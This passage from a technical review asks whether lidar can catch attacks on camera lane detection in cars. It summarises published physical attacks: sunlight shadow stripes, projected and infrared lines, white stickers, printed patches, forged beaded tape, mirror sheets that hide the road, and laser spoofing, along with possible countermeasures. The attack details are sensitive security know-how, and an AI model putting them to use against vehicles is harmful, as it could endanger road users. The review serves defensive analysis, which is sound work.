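The labels often reward networks for inferring lines where there are no returns. For LiSV-3DLane, people marked a few points along each line. Software then searched nearby for bright returns that lay flat on the road, a condition meant to exclude bright kerbs and shrubs, and drew a smooth curve through them. The curve crosses gaps between dashes and any other stretch without returns, and a network trained on it learns to do the same.

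Pandar128 has stricter labelling rules, which exclude hidden lines and require every labelled point to lie on the physical marking. But the method still fits a continuous line and can score well where the network marked few cells correctly. In the third sequence, the fitted line scored 0.93 and the marked cells scored 0.74. Small errors at the edges of the paint explain part of that difference, so it does not directly measure how much of the line was guessed.

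*LIE* (Mazumder and Flohr, 2026) provides stronger evidence that networks rely on more than visible paint. Its lidar-only network maps lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road edges. Mazumder and Flohr tested it on nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore with a 32-beam lidar. Many of the standard test drives pass through places that also appear in the training data, so they repeated the test with training and test areas that do not overlap.

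The network's average precision for lane dividers fell from 57.8 to 27.1 in new areas. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres. Paint reflects a laser the same way on an unfamiliar street, so a network that mainly detected paint should not lose half its score there. Much of the original score probably came from memorising particular roads or types of road, although the new areas may also be harder for other reasons. Camera networks have the same problem, and one of them, MapTR, fell from 51.5 to 20.7.

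The long-range test supports the same conclusion. Mazumder and Flohr doubled the mapped distance from 30 to 60 metres ahead, and the overlap between detected and labelled dividers fell only from 61.0% to 59.2%. A lidar of this type has about 1.3 degrees between beams, so from a height of 1.8 metres it lays only one or two scan lines per sweep on a flat road between 30 and 60 metres away. Combining sweeps adds some points, and they also doubled the size of the grid cells, which makes overlap easier to achieve. Even so, the network's input can hardly have included most of the distant paint.

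Mazumder and Flohr report an average overlap for all three map elements of 58.0% overall, 49.1% in rain and 48.6% at night. Darkness should not affect a lidar. They found that all the night scenes and several of the rainy ones came from one residential neighbourhood, where similar driveways are labelled inconsistently. The lower rain score may therefore reflect the neighbourhood as much as the rain.

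Changing the sensor and city also had a large effect. On Argoverse 2, a dataset from six US cities, the network's overlap for dividers was 24.0% without retraining and 58.6% after training on a tenth of the new data. A carmaker could not assume that a score from one lidar would hold for another.

The published component tests do not measure the role of paint in the obvious way, by removing intensity from the input and seeing how far the score falls. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of LiLaDet, and Mazumder and Flohr removed parts of a training scheme that teaches the network from a detailed intensity map of the city. That scheme raised the average overlap from 56.5% to 58.0%, but the network received each point's intensity both with and without the scheme. Certad and colleagues compared corrected with uncorrected intensity, which shows that the quality of the signal matters to a threshold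 program.

A network might use intensity on most roads but ignore it when the road shape makes the positions of the lines clear. Removing all intensity would not reveal this. A more informative test would delete only the returns from one line, or give them the brightness of asphalt, and leave everything else unchanged. If the network still drew the line with the same confidence, its output would not be evidence of paint there.

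A lane line inferred from the kerb can still help against a road-surface patch. The patch does not move the kerb, so the inferred position may reveal that the camera is wrong. But the inference could also hide signs of the patch, such as real paint missing where the patch covers it, and it could be wrong where crews have recently moved the lines. A cross-check would need to account for whether each line was detected from paint or inferred, and an F1 score does not show this.

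### Do filled-in pixels count as evidence?

In *Super LiDAR Intensity for Robotic Perception* (2025), Gao, Zhang and colleagues use a network to fill the gaps in lidar data before they look for lines. Their lidar, the Livox MID-360, is cheap and follows a different scanning path on every sweep, so its points gradually cover the whole scene while it stands still.

The team parked a robot at many places for 60 seconds each and combined 500 scans into a dense intensity image. They trained a network to predict the dense image from five scans. A moving robot can't align its scans perfectly, so they added random shifts and rotations to the training data. The network also receives distances, which it uses to correct for range and angle.

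Gao and colleagues used LaneATT, a lane detector designed for camera images, to find lanes in the filled-in images. They trained it on an existing camera dataset and then on 1,300 of their own images. On 200 test images with up to four lanes each, accuracy ranged from 93.3% to 96.1% across three environments with different lighting. The average false detection rate was 6.1% and the average miss rate was 6.2%. These results show that sparse lidar data can support lane detection, at least from a ground robot in surroundings like those used for training.

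A bright pixel in the network's output may not have come from paint. The input has a hundredth as many scans as the target image, so the network has to estimate many of the pixels from their surroundings. A bright pixel is a reasonable estimate between two bright returns on the same dash, but a guess in the gap between two dashes.

A small false marking could matter to a lane detector but would barely change the error measures for the whole image. The network's root-mean-square error was 0.049 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. If the network added a false dash covering a thousandth of an image, with an error of 0.5 in each pixel, the mean squared error would rise by 0.00025, or about a tenth.

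Filled-in pixels also do not add independent readings. If a network computes a hundred pixels from five returns, software that treats the pixels as a hundred measurements of that piece of road, rather than five, will calculate a confidence that is far too high. The five scans take about half a second to collect. A car at 45 mph moves 10 metres in that time, so alignment errors would matter more than they do for a slow robot.

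In *Cyclops*, Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026) turn filled-in intensity images into synthetic colour video. Ordinary camera software can then run without a camera, even in near darkness. To reduce flicker, the network also uses its previous output image. The researchers intend this only as a memory of appearance, but it is another way for something other than the current lidar returns to influence the picture.

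A plausible synthetic image generated from lidar may be good enough for a robot that needs to drive at night, but it has two drawbacks as a check on a camera. Its colours and textures come partly from the training images. Also, if the same lane detector processes both the camera image and the synthetic one, a flaw in that detector can affect both results.

A simple precaution would be to record which pixels received a real return. The software could use the filled-in image to propose a line and then count the measured bright returns along it, much as the threshold program does. It would treat the line as observed if there were many such returns and as a guess if there were none, however clear the line looked in the image.

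## Whether stickers and patches made to fool cameras appear in lidar

Counting the measured returns along a line helps against an attacker only if the attacker's material produces no bright returns. Nobody appears to have published a lidar scan of an attack on camera lane detection. Researchers have measured how these attacks affect cameras, but we can only infer how they appear in lidar from what they leave on the road and from measurements of similar materials.

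Some attacks add a line where there is no paint. A lidar should detect no line there, but this is weak evidence of an attack because lidar can also miss real lines when the paint is worn or wet. Other attacks shift the camera's estimate of where the real lines are. Unless the attacker's material covers the paint, a lidar should detect those lines in their true positions, which contradicts the camera's estimate much more clearly.

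### Stripes made of sunlight

Attacks that use only light are the easiest to assess because they leave no material on the road. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) describes the Negative Shadow attack, in which the attacker puts up a canopy on private land beside a road. The canopy casts a shadow on the road, and sunlight passing through two long slots in the canopy forms two bright stripes within the shadow.

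The researchers varied the length, width, position and angle of a stripe and tested each version on three camera lane detectors. All three detected stripes as painted lines if they were 6 to 36 centimetres wide, longer than 10 metres and within 15 degrees of the real line's direction. In simulated driving with OpenPilot, a single stripe did not take the car off course, because the software soon returned to following the real line or the kerb. Two parallel stripes did take it off course, with an average success rate of 93% when they were 35 metres long.

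In an outdoor test, a Honda Civic running a 2023 version of OpenPilot left its painted lane, followed stripes 18.5 metres long and hit cardboard barriers. Driving without lane lines had already become the default by that version, so that change did not remove the weakness. The painted lane was only 1.6 metres wide, narrower than the car, which made the test less realistic.

Some near-infrared sunlight reaches a lidar's detector, but it should not look like paint, because the sensor is designed to detect brief echoes of its own pulses. Muckenhuber, Holzer and Bockaj (2020), in *Automotive Lidar Modelling Approach Based on Material Properties and Lidar Capabilities*, explain how a related sensor, a time-of-flight camera, removes sunlight. Each pixel divides the incoming light between two stores, in step with the sensor's flashing light, and subtracts one from the other, so steady sunlight,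 which fills both equally, cancels out.

The stripes should therefore be missing from the lidar data, apart from a little extra noise, while the real lines keep their usual brightness. In the outdoor test, the stripes were about 0.65 metres from the painted lines, so a check using the Pandar128 benchmark's 0.2-metre tolerance would detect the difference.

An attacker can also make the difference small at first. One stripe that deceived all three detectors began 10 centimetres from the real line and diverged from it at 8 degrees, so it would be about 1.5 metres away after 10 metres. The check would have to compare the lines well ahead of the car, where a lidar has the fewest points.

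Camera-only defences were of limited help. Software that tracked lines from frame to frame rejected 58.5% to 68% of the false lines. The best image filter, extreme JPEG compression, removed 39% to 45% but visibly degraded the picture. The researchers leave combining sensors to future work.

### Projected lines and infrared lasers

A projector can put false lines on a road. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed that a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye driver-assistance system treat some projected images as real objects. They also used a drone with a portable projector, and they report that false images made a car steer into the oncoming lane. The attack works only in the dark, and a driver can easily notice it.

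*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes a similar test in which a projector cast false lane lines onto a track five seconds into the drive. The steering deviated strongly, but the computer's processing time hardly changed, so software that monitors for unusual processing delays would miss this attack.

A lidar can expose a projected pedestrian by measuring distance, because there is only flat road where the camera detects a person. Distance can't expose a projected lane line, since a painted line is practically flat too, so only intensity can distinguish the two. Visible light from a projector should not affect the intensity reading, because a lidar's optical filter blocks most light outside the laser's narrow band.

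An infrared laser line is harder for a driver to notice. *Weaponizing Infrared Against Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (Ju, Woo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on car cameras that have no infrared filter and so detect light that people cannot see. In simulation, the team deceived a lane detection network, LaneNet, both by extending a real line in a false direction and by adding a false line between two real ones. When the team, at KAIST in South Korea, shone infrared lasers onto miniature tracks, both LaneNet and a second network, LaneATT, detected the false lines. The two-page paper gives no success rates, and the team had not yet tested the attack on a real vehicle.

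Ju and colleagues do not state their laser's wavelength, but it may be close to a lidar's. Many lidars use 905 nanometres, which is within the 800 to 1,000 nanometre range where camera sensors have very similar sensitivity curves, according to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025). Even at 905 nanometres, a continuous laser would add background light rather than echoes. It might hide some weak returns from the road, but it should not produce a bright line in the lidar data. An attacker who pulsed the laser to imitate echoes would be attacking the lidar itself.

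### Thin white stickers on bare asphalt

Unlike light, a sticker can reflect a lidar's pulses. Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), gave a full account of the sticker attack on a Tesla. They found where the Autopilot computer of a Model S stored its camera images and its detected lanes. This let them add digital stickers to an image and see what the car would detect. A search program then looked for the sticker with the highest score,

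$$S = \frac{V_{lane}}{V_{sticker}},$$

where $V_{lane}$ is the total strength of the false line in the car's output and $V_{sticker}$ is the total brightness that the sticker adds to the camera image. A high score means that a barely visible sticker produces a strong line.

The best stickers for five different scenes were 1 to 5 centimetres wide and 59 to 133 centimetres long. They brightened the image by only 7 to 28 on a scale of 0 to 255. For the road test, the team used real white stickers, either a single strip 1.5 metres long and 1 centimetre wide or two shorter ones. The car detected the single strip as a line at distances of 3 to 15 metres.

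They then placed stickers at a crossroads, where the normal lane lines stop. The car followed the false line 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane at about 40 km/h. The paper says this took 0.918 seconds, too little time for a driver to react. A car crossing the road at 30 degrees at this speed would take exactly that long, so the figure may have been calculated rather than measured.

A lidar would have trouble detecting such a thin strip. At 10 metres, three or four scan lines from the coarser sensor in the earlier calculation, which has 0.4 degrees between beams, cross a strip 1.5 metres long. Points on each scan line are 3.5 centimetres apart, so if the laser spot is 1.5 centimetres wide, only two or three points in total touch the strip, and each also covers some asphalt. A sensor with 0.1 degrees between beams gets about ten, still too few for the Austrian threshold program, which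 rejects lines with ten points or fewer. At 20 metres, the coarser sensor usually gets one point or none.

So a lidar would probably not confirm the false line until the car was very close to it. Jing and colleagues suggest adding lidar, radar, sonar or satellite positioning as a defence, but they tested none of these. They also suggest rejecting lines that are much smaller than normal, which a lidar program does automatically if it requires a minimum number of points.

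The crossroads is still a difficult case for a lidar check because it has no real paint to mark the car's proper path. The lidar data would show only that nothing supports the line the camera detected. D2 and D3, the worn lines on the German motorway, were real but could have produced the same disagreement between camera and lidar. If an attacker used wider stickers, the result would depend on how well their material reflects a laser.

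### What plain white plastic returns to a laser

No one seems to have published the reflectance of sign vinyl at 905 or 1,550 nanometres, the two wavelengths that matter most here. *Operation of a Pulsed Laser Distance Meter*, by the Austrian laser instrument maker RIEGL, lists the reflectance of similar materials at about 900 nanometres, on a scale where a perfectly white diffuse surface is 100%.

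| Material | Reflectance |
|---|---|
| Black neoprene | 5% |
| Asphalt with pebbles | 17% |
| Opaque black plastic | 17% |
| Smooth concrete | 24% |
| Clear plastic | 50% |
| White paper | Up to 100% |
| Opaque white plastic | 110% |

The plastics are glossy, and their values apply only when the beam hits them head-on. At that angle, the surface of the white plastic also acts as a partial mirror and sends extra light straight back, so its value exceeds 100%. A lidar aimed along a road receives none of this extra light.

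Suppose a white sticker without the mirror reflection has a reflectance of 80%. If it were matt, its lidar contrast with asphalt would be

$$C = \frac{80 - 17}{17} \approx 3.7,$$

which is comparable to a fairly good beaded line on the German motorway. A glossy sticker would do much worse. According to the standard reflection equations, smooth plastic reflects away about 39% of a roof-mounted lidar's light at 10 metres and 60% at 20 metres. Light scattered by the white pigment underneath loses a similar share on its way out. These losses would reduce the sticker's contrast to about 0.9 at 10 metres. At 20 metres, the sticker would look slightly darker than the asphalt.

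This calculation is approximate because a sticker pressed onto rough asphalt is not perfectly smooth. Still, lines D2 and D3, which had few working beads, barely stood out in the lidar data, and this supports the view that white pigment alone is not enough. But those lines were also old and probably dirty, so a new matt sticker could be considerably brighter.

Better measurements exist for some other materials. *Angle-dependent spectral reflectance material dataset* (Ritter, Rott and colleagues, 2023) gives the reflectance of many surfaces at 945 nanometres, measured every 10 degrees from head-on to 80 degrees. *Updating “Angle-dependent spectral reflectance material dataset”* (Ritter, 2023) adds polymer foil and glossy and matt car varnish. These samples could help to test the gloss calculation, but only at close range, because light from a lidar 1.8 metres above the road already arrives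 at 80 degrees when it lands 10 metres ahead.

Dark surfaces are especially hard to measure at shallow angles. Muckenhuber and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on a diffuse target with a reflectance of 10%. When such a target is tilted by 80 degrees, the cosine law predicts a reading of 1.7%. They warn that readings for targets this dark may be 1 to 5 percentage points too high at steep tilts, so the error could be as large as the predicted reading. Asphalt is not much brighter than that target, so its contrast with a sticker 10 metres away is uncertain even in good laboratory data.

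Results at one wavelength carry over to most car lidars. Muckenhuber and colleagues compared 488 spectra of road-related materials from a NASA library and found almost no difference in reflectance between 940 nanometres and either 840 or 900. At 1,560 nanometres, the reflectance of some materials differed by up to 60 percentage points, with vegetation among the most variable. A sticker's reflectance at 905 nanometres is therefore a poor guide to what a 1,550-nanometre lidar would record.

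*Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (2024) reports that black electrical tape reflects little near-infrared light, but gives no percentage. Black tape on asphalt would probably be hard to detect with lidar or appear as a slightly darker strip.

### Printed patches and their inks

For a patch, the ink's near-infrared reflectance also matters. Black inks that look alike can reflect near-infrared light very differently. *Assessing the Spectral Characteristics of Dye- and Pigment-Based Inkjet Prints* compared prints on photo paper. The pigment-based black reflected almost nothing at any visible or near-infrared wavelength tested, while the dye-based black was much more reflective in the near infrared than in the visible range.

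Office inks vary just as much. *An examination of handwritten signatures forged using photosensitive signature stamp* reports that ten black stamp inks stayed dark up to 1,000 nanometres and six erasable black gel inks vanished at 715 nanometres. Three of the fifteen ordinary black gel inks tested had disappeared by 1,000 nanometres.

Carbon is usually why a black material stays dark in the near infrared. In *Improvement of near-infrared (NIR) reflectivity and black color tone*, carbon black reflected 11.7% of the near-infrared part of sunlight, while three commercial blacks designed to stay cool reflected 40% to 52%. These figures are averages over a wide band, not values at 905 nanometres. There is less evidence for 1,550 nanometres. *Identification of Textile Fibres Using a Near Infra-Red (NIR) Camera* shows a rainbow-coloured fabric photographed through a 1,550-nanometre filter. The colours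 disappeared, but areas with graphite-based dye stayed black.

Coloured prints can also look alike to people but absorb different amounts of near-infrared light. *Development and Characterization of Near-Infrared Detectable Twin Dye Patterns on Polyester Packaging* describes pairs of red, blue and olive prints made this way, which differ between 750 and 900 nanometres. *Separating Information on Transparent Polypropylene Labels on Packaging with Dual Properties* describes labels printed on an ordinary colour laser printer, with graphics that appear only in the near infrared.

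An attacker who ignored lidar could therefore produce very different lidar images from the same design, depending on the ink. A Dirty Road Patch might be printed on white plastic, with its copied lane lines left unprinted. If the ink contains carbon, the asphalt-coloured background stays dark in the near infrared, and the copied lines may appear as pale strips at close range, though without beads they would fade with distance. If the ink is a dye that is transparent in the near infrared, the background looks as pale as the lines, and the lidar would record a broad bright sheet without lines.

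Neither image would look like a normal beaded road. A well-maintained line would lose most of its brightness where the patch began and regain it at the far end, 24 to 36 metres later. This change is a useful warning sign, but a long repair or a stretch of fresh asphalt could also cause it.

The width of the patch matters as much as the ink. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen tested digital patches 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long. These reach roughly to the lines of a highway lane, whereas the original 5.4-metre-wide patch covers them completely. A lidar might still detect much of the real paint with the narrower patch.

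The table gives results for four camera networks in 60 attack scenarios. Accuracy here is the share of points on the lane's two lines that the network placed within 20 pixels of the correct position.

| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, patch | Accuracy, drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 51% | 78% |
| SCNN | 89% | 58% | 72% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 36% | 58% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 53% | 68% |

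The real lines were still visible after the false one was drawn, but all four networks located them less accurately. An added line can therefore also shift the camera's estimate of the real lane. On a dry road with good paint, a lidar should still detect the original lines after such an attack. The lidar would also detect the false line if the attacker used beaded road paint.

These patches were designed with full knowledge of each network. When the attacker could only query the network, a patch reduced LaneATT's accuracy from 94% to 87%, a smaller drop than a drawn line caused. An attacker without access to the software may prefer to draw a line.

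*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), which describes printed road posters that make camera systems detect objects that are not there, is more optimistic about lidar. It says that altering lidar data typically requires complex equipment such as laser diodes or industrial 3D printers. That is reasonable for a false car or pedestrian, which needs a shape, but a false lane line needs only the right brightness, which paint or tape can supply.

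### Sealed cracks, tar strips and removed markings

Ordinary roads contain many marks that a camera can mistake for lane lines. Smooth bitumen over a crack or joint looks dark from most directions but can shine like a white line when the sun is low. The black roadworks tape caused a false alarm in this way in 3M's camera test near Versailles.

A lidar should rarely confirm such a strip as a painted marking, because bitumen is smooth and dark, like that tape. The strip would probably look darker than the surrounding asphalt or return nothing. This is an inference, because the Indiana researchers measured how sealant disturbed readings of painted lines on US-52 but did not measure the reflectance of sealant by itself. Shadows from railings and poles should be as easy to reject as the Negative Shadow stripes.

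If these expectations are right, a lidar check would prevent some ordinary camera errors as well as attacks. Most lines that only the camera detects would also have innocent causes, so software should not treat each one as an attack.

Removed markings are less predictable. Road crews may grind or blast a line off, which leaves a scar that a camera can still detect. If all the beads are gone, the scar's lidar intensity should be much like that of rough asphalt. If some remain in the pavement, the lidar could register a line that no longer applies. Painting over an old marking does not always hide it from lidar. On the bike path in Indiana, painted-over white tape still gave about half the intensity of exposed tape.

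Roadworks can make an accurate lidar reading misleading. In Germany, temporary yellow lines take priority over the permanent white ones, which crews often leave in place. Both are real markings, and intensity from a single laser wavelength does not reveal their colour. Lidar might therefore confirm that the white line is paint while the camera correctly follows the yellow one.

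## Whether an attacker can make lidar agree, or make it see nothing

Road crews often mark temporary lanes through roadworks with adhesive tape. The tape contains glass beads so that drivers can see it at night, and the beads also make it bright to a lidar. An attacker could probably forge agreement between the camera and the lidar by laying the same tape across a lane, because both sensors would detect the false line.

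### A false line made of real marking material

In this case, the camera correctly detects a stripe and the lidar correctly measures a strong return. The mistake is concluding that the road authority put the stripe there, because intensity gives information only about the surface, not about who laid the stripe or whether they had permission.

Let $E$ be a row of bright returns, $F$ the possibility that the line is forged, and $A$ the possibility that it is authorised. Then

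$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid A)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(A)}.$$

If the genuine and forged lines are made of the same tape, both are equally likely to produce bright returns. The first ratio on the right is then 1, and the lidar reading doesn't change the odds of a forgery. If the forger uses a printed sheet without beads, bright returns are less likely and the ratio falls below 1, so a bright reading is evidence that the line is genuine. Lidar intensity can therefore help detect poor imitations of road markings, but not forgeries made of real marking material.

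The second ratio is tiny, because lawful temporary tape is common and attacks are rare. If, for example, a car encountered 10,000 stretches of lawful tape for every forged one, software that raised an alarm at all unfamiliar tape would give 10,000 false alarms for each attack it caught.

The tests of 3M's tape in Dresden and Michigan suggest that a lidar would detect forged tape well. On a wet road, a forged line with high-index beads might even be brighter than the genuine paint beside it. But the Michigan lidar lost even wet-reflective markings in the rain, so this advantage is uncertain.

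A forged line leaves the genuine ones in place, so where the lidar still detects them, the software has to choose between them and the forged line. In the camera tests, a short false line on a marked road rarely misled OpenPilot, but a 36-metre one misled it about half the time. A forged line that both the camera and the lidar detect is more dangerous where the genuine lines are worn or missing.

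### Maps, lane width, continuity and traffic

To expose a forged line, the software needs evidence about the lane as a whole. A stored map is the obvious source because it records where the authorised lines were when the road was surveyed. A false line a metre from the mapped one would stand out, but so would every lawful temporary line that the map doesn't yet include.

A map also helps only if the error in the car's estimated position is smaller than the shift to be detected. Many self-driving systems estimate their position by matching successive lidar scans, which an attacker can disrupt. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (*MirrorDrift*, 2026) used a motorised mirror to cause position errors of up to 6.03 metres in real-world tests of three scan-matching programs. The lidar was an AT-128, a recent model designed to reject outside laser pulses, but this didn't help because the mirror reflected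 the sensor's own pulses.

Inertial sensors measure a vehicle's acceleration and rotation, giving a separate estimate of its movement. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used that estimate to detect laser attacks on lidar positioning. Adding an inertial sensor isn't enough by itself, since two of the three programs in the mirror tests already combined lidar with inertial data.

Checking lane width requires no map. If a false line veers away from the true one, as one of the light stripes did, the lane appears to widen or narrow within a few metres. But a pair of false lines a normal distance apart would pass this check, and lawful roadworks could fail it because they often narrow a lane.

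A lawful diversion usually has signs, cones or barriers, and its lines join the permanent ones at both ends. Cones and barriers have height, so a lidar can detect them by shape, without intensity. Tape that starts abruptly, crosses an intact line and has no roadworks around it is suspicious. These clues can mislead, though, because crews sometimes leave old tape behind and an attacker can put out cones.

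If several vehicles ahead drive straight across a line, it is probably not a lane boundary. This evidence is missing on an empty road, and the Dirty Road Patch scenario assumes that no vehicle is close ahead. Human drivers may also follow a convincing false line, and their paths would then seem to confirm it.

Each of these warning signs can have an innocent explanation, so no single one would justify ignoring a line. But passing all four checks would be much harder for a forger than buying the right tape.

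### Forged agreement in a simulation

The closest published test of forged agreement used phantom objects instead of lane lines. Khan and Hasan (*Cross-Modal Phantom*, 2026) added a false car or pedestrian to each of 400 scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset. They put an image of the object into the camera picture and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data, 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detection system reported the phantom in 342 scenes, or 85.5%.

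This shows that a detector may accept false data when the two sensors agree, but it is weaker evidence that the agreement caused the error. The system relied on PointPillars, a network designed to find objects in lidar points, and Khan and Hasan took their phantoms from real cars and pedestrians in the dataset. The detector might therefore have accepted the false lidar points even without the camera image.

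Khan and Hasan didn't build the equipment that a physical attack would need. They envision an infrared projector for the camera and a device that injects false signals into the lidar. Both signals would have to arrive within the same cycle of about a tenth of a second and stay aligned as the car moved. Marking tape avoids this problem because both sensors detect the same object in the same place.

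### Flat surfaces that return nothing

An attacker could also try to hide the road surface from the lidar. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) did this in *Invisible but Detected* to make a detector report cars that weren't there. A real car blocks laser pulses and leaves a gap in the points behind it, and some detectors have learned to associate such gaps with cars. The attack, Shadow Hack, uses a flat material on the road to produce a similar gap.

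The researchers first measured how well three materials hid the road from five lidars mounted 1.73 metres high. At each distance from 1 to 14 metres, they recorded ten frames and compared the number of points on the material, $P_s$, with the number on plain asphalt, $P_b$:

$$\text{removal rate} = 1 - \frac{P_s}{P_b}.$$

The percentages in the table are averages over distance unless it says otherwise.

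| Lidar | Wavelength | Mirror sheet | Infrared-cutting film | Infrared-absorbing cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | 905 nm | 99.8% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| OS0-64 | 865 nm | 98.3% | 97.2% | Below 10% at most distances |
| OS1-64 | 865 nm | 98.2% | 99.2% at 4 m, 93.3% at 10 m | Below 10% at most distances |
| QT128 | 940 nm | 96.5% | About 100% at 5–7 m, often below 50% elsewhere | Below 10% at most distances |
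| M1 | 905 nm | 99.0% | 88.5% | Low |

The mirror sheet worked on every sensor because it reflects the pulses forwards, away from the car, whatever their wavelength. The other materials were less predictable. The VLP-16 and the M1 both use 905 nanometres, but the cloth hid the road only from the VLP-16, so wavelength can't be the whole explanation. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this older sensor has a less sensitive receiver or weaker pulses. Success against a VLP-16 is therefore poor evidence that an attack would work on a newer lidar.

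On a real road, the mirror sheet made PointPillars detect a car that wasn't there in every frame at 10 metres and in 98% of frames at 15 metres, but in none at 5, 20 or 25 metres. In a simulated test, adding a camera didn't prevent the error, because the combined system accepted an object if either sensor detected one.

The attack depended heavily on how people labelled the training data. In KITTI, 332 of the 28,242 car labels contain no lidar points, so a detector can learn to report a car where the lidar measured nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the attack failed against versions of PointPillars trained on two other datasets, nuScenes and Lyft, which label only objects with lidar points.

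### What Shadow Hack implies for lane lines

The material measurements should also apply to lane lines, because a mirror sheet covering a line keeps the pulses from reaching the beads, however good the paint is. The success rates against car detectors don't apply, because a lane program looks for bright points on the road, not the shadow of a vehicle.

Lane networks trained on continuous labels, such as LiSV-3DLane's, may have a related weakness. They learn to bridge gaps, so they might draw a line across the hole and hide that the lidar measured nothing there.

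The material tests also stopped at 14 metres, while a useful lane check has to work 20 to 40 metres ahead. At 11 and 12 metres, none of the OS1-64's scan lines crossed the sample, so the researchers couldn't calculate a removal rate. By the earlier formula, its scan lines are about a metre apart at that distance, so software could easily overlook a small hole in the road data.

The removal rate also doesn't measure the brightness of the points that remain. That is fine for a study of missing road, but a lane program can no longer detect a line as soon as its returns are as dull as those from asphalt. The cloth that left most of the points in place might still have hidden a painted line by dulling its returns, which would leave no hole in the lidar data.

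A hole in the lidar data is a warning sign, because a worn line still returns about as much light as asphalt, whereas a mirror sheet leaves an empty patch surrounded by road points. Software could look for places where the lidar should have measured the road but received nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues' defence uses a similar idea, rejecting a detected car if its box contains too few points. With suitable settings, it stopped the attack in all 111 frames they tested.

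But puddles and smooth crack sealant can leave holes too, and Kobayashi and colleagues note that a mirror sheet can resemble a puddle from a distance. A hole is therefore most useful as a warning sign on a dry road. The attack also works best on dry roads, because water droplets on the sheet make it less effective.

Hiding a line from the lidar can remove evidence that contradicts a deceived camera, but it can't by itself make the lidar agree with the camera about a false line. The effect on the car depends on whether the software treats missing lidar data as a reason for caution or relies on the camera alone.

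### Upright mirrors

A mirror beside or in front of a real object can hide it from the lidar or make a copy of it appear elsewhere. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects on an Ouster OS1-128. With the car stationary, a mirror removed a traffic cone from the lidar data at all four angles they tried.

To create a phantom, the mirror sends the pulse on to another surface, and the echo returns by the same route. The lidar assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line and records the distance

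$$d = d_{LM} + d_{MS},$$

where the first term covers the stretch from sensor to mirror and the second the stretch from mirror to the other surface. The lidar therefore places a point behind the mirror where there may be nothing. In road trials at no more than 8 km/h, such phantoms made a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, brake unnecessarily.

This kind of attack seems poorly suited to making a false lane line. According to Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, the phantom's intensity is approximately

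$$I_{phantom} \approx \rho_m^2\, I_{object},$$

where $\rho_m$ is the share of light that the mirror reflects. The square appears because the light meets the mirror twice. A mirror that reflects 90% of the light leaves 81% of the original intensity. It could show a dimmer copy of a real lane line in the wrong place, but it couldn't make plain asphalt look like paint. The copy would also appear only in directions that pass through the mirror. This is an inference from the optics, as neither team tried to copy a lane line.

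The MirrorGuard software removed 96.3% of a phantom car's points from recordings of the attack and left 99.99% of all other points untouched. It wouldn't restore a line hidden by a flat sheet, because it looks for phantoms behind upright boards and doesn't recover hidden objects. Bouferroum and colleagues leave open how to distinguish an attack from ordinary reflections in wet roads and glass buildings.

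### Laser attacks

A distant attacker can use a laser to remove real points from a lidar scan or inject false ones. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, attacked a car travelling at 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. Their removal attack sends so many pulses that the lidar loses the real echoes. It succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as the car's braking distance.

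Some recent lidars use pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether a returning pulse matches the one the sensor sent. An adapted version of the attack overcame this protection and removed at least 96% of the points in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. A highway lane 20 metres ahead is only about 10 degrees wide, so an attack on this scale could in principle hide both lane lines. It would also hide everything else in that area, which software should recognise as a sensor failure, not as a road without markings. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the data left by this kind of attack as close to random noise.

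Injecting false points is harder because the attacker has to know the sensor's scan pattern and where it is pointing at each moment. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which makes injection impractical. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues injected more than 1,000 points into the data of a car at 60 km/h. They included this attack because some vehicles may still carry older sensors. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) conclude that it is still difficult to place a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar.

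An attacker can also adjust the intensity of injected points. Spoofed points on a VLP-16 usually have values of 250 to 255, far brighter than most cars, which makes detectors less likely to accept them. Sako, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Poster*, reduced the values to about 60 to 75. When they changed the intensity of a car's points in a recorded scene, detection confidence fell from 0.48 for the original points to 0.42 at the reduced intensity and 0.17 at full brightness.

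An attacker forging lane lines might not need to make this adjustment, because the VLP-16 uses the top of its intensity scale for retroreflectors. The main difficulty would be placing the false points accurately. To draw a narrow line, the laser would have to replace a few chosen points on each scan line without disturbing their neighbours, in every sweep as the car approached.

None of these laser or mirror experiments produced a false lane line or changed the measured intensity of the road surface to imitate paint. Research on lidar attacks has concentrated on obstacles. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey devoted to object detection, analyses 19 physical attacks. It is therefore unknown how hard it would be to draw a false line with a laser, but tape remains a concern because the marking tests already show that lidars detect it.

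### What lidar adds to the attacker's task

| Method | Effect on the lidar | Knowledge of the lidar | Attacker's presence | Main risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking tape or beaded paint | A false line | None | Only while laying it | Every driver can see it |
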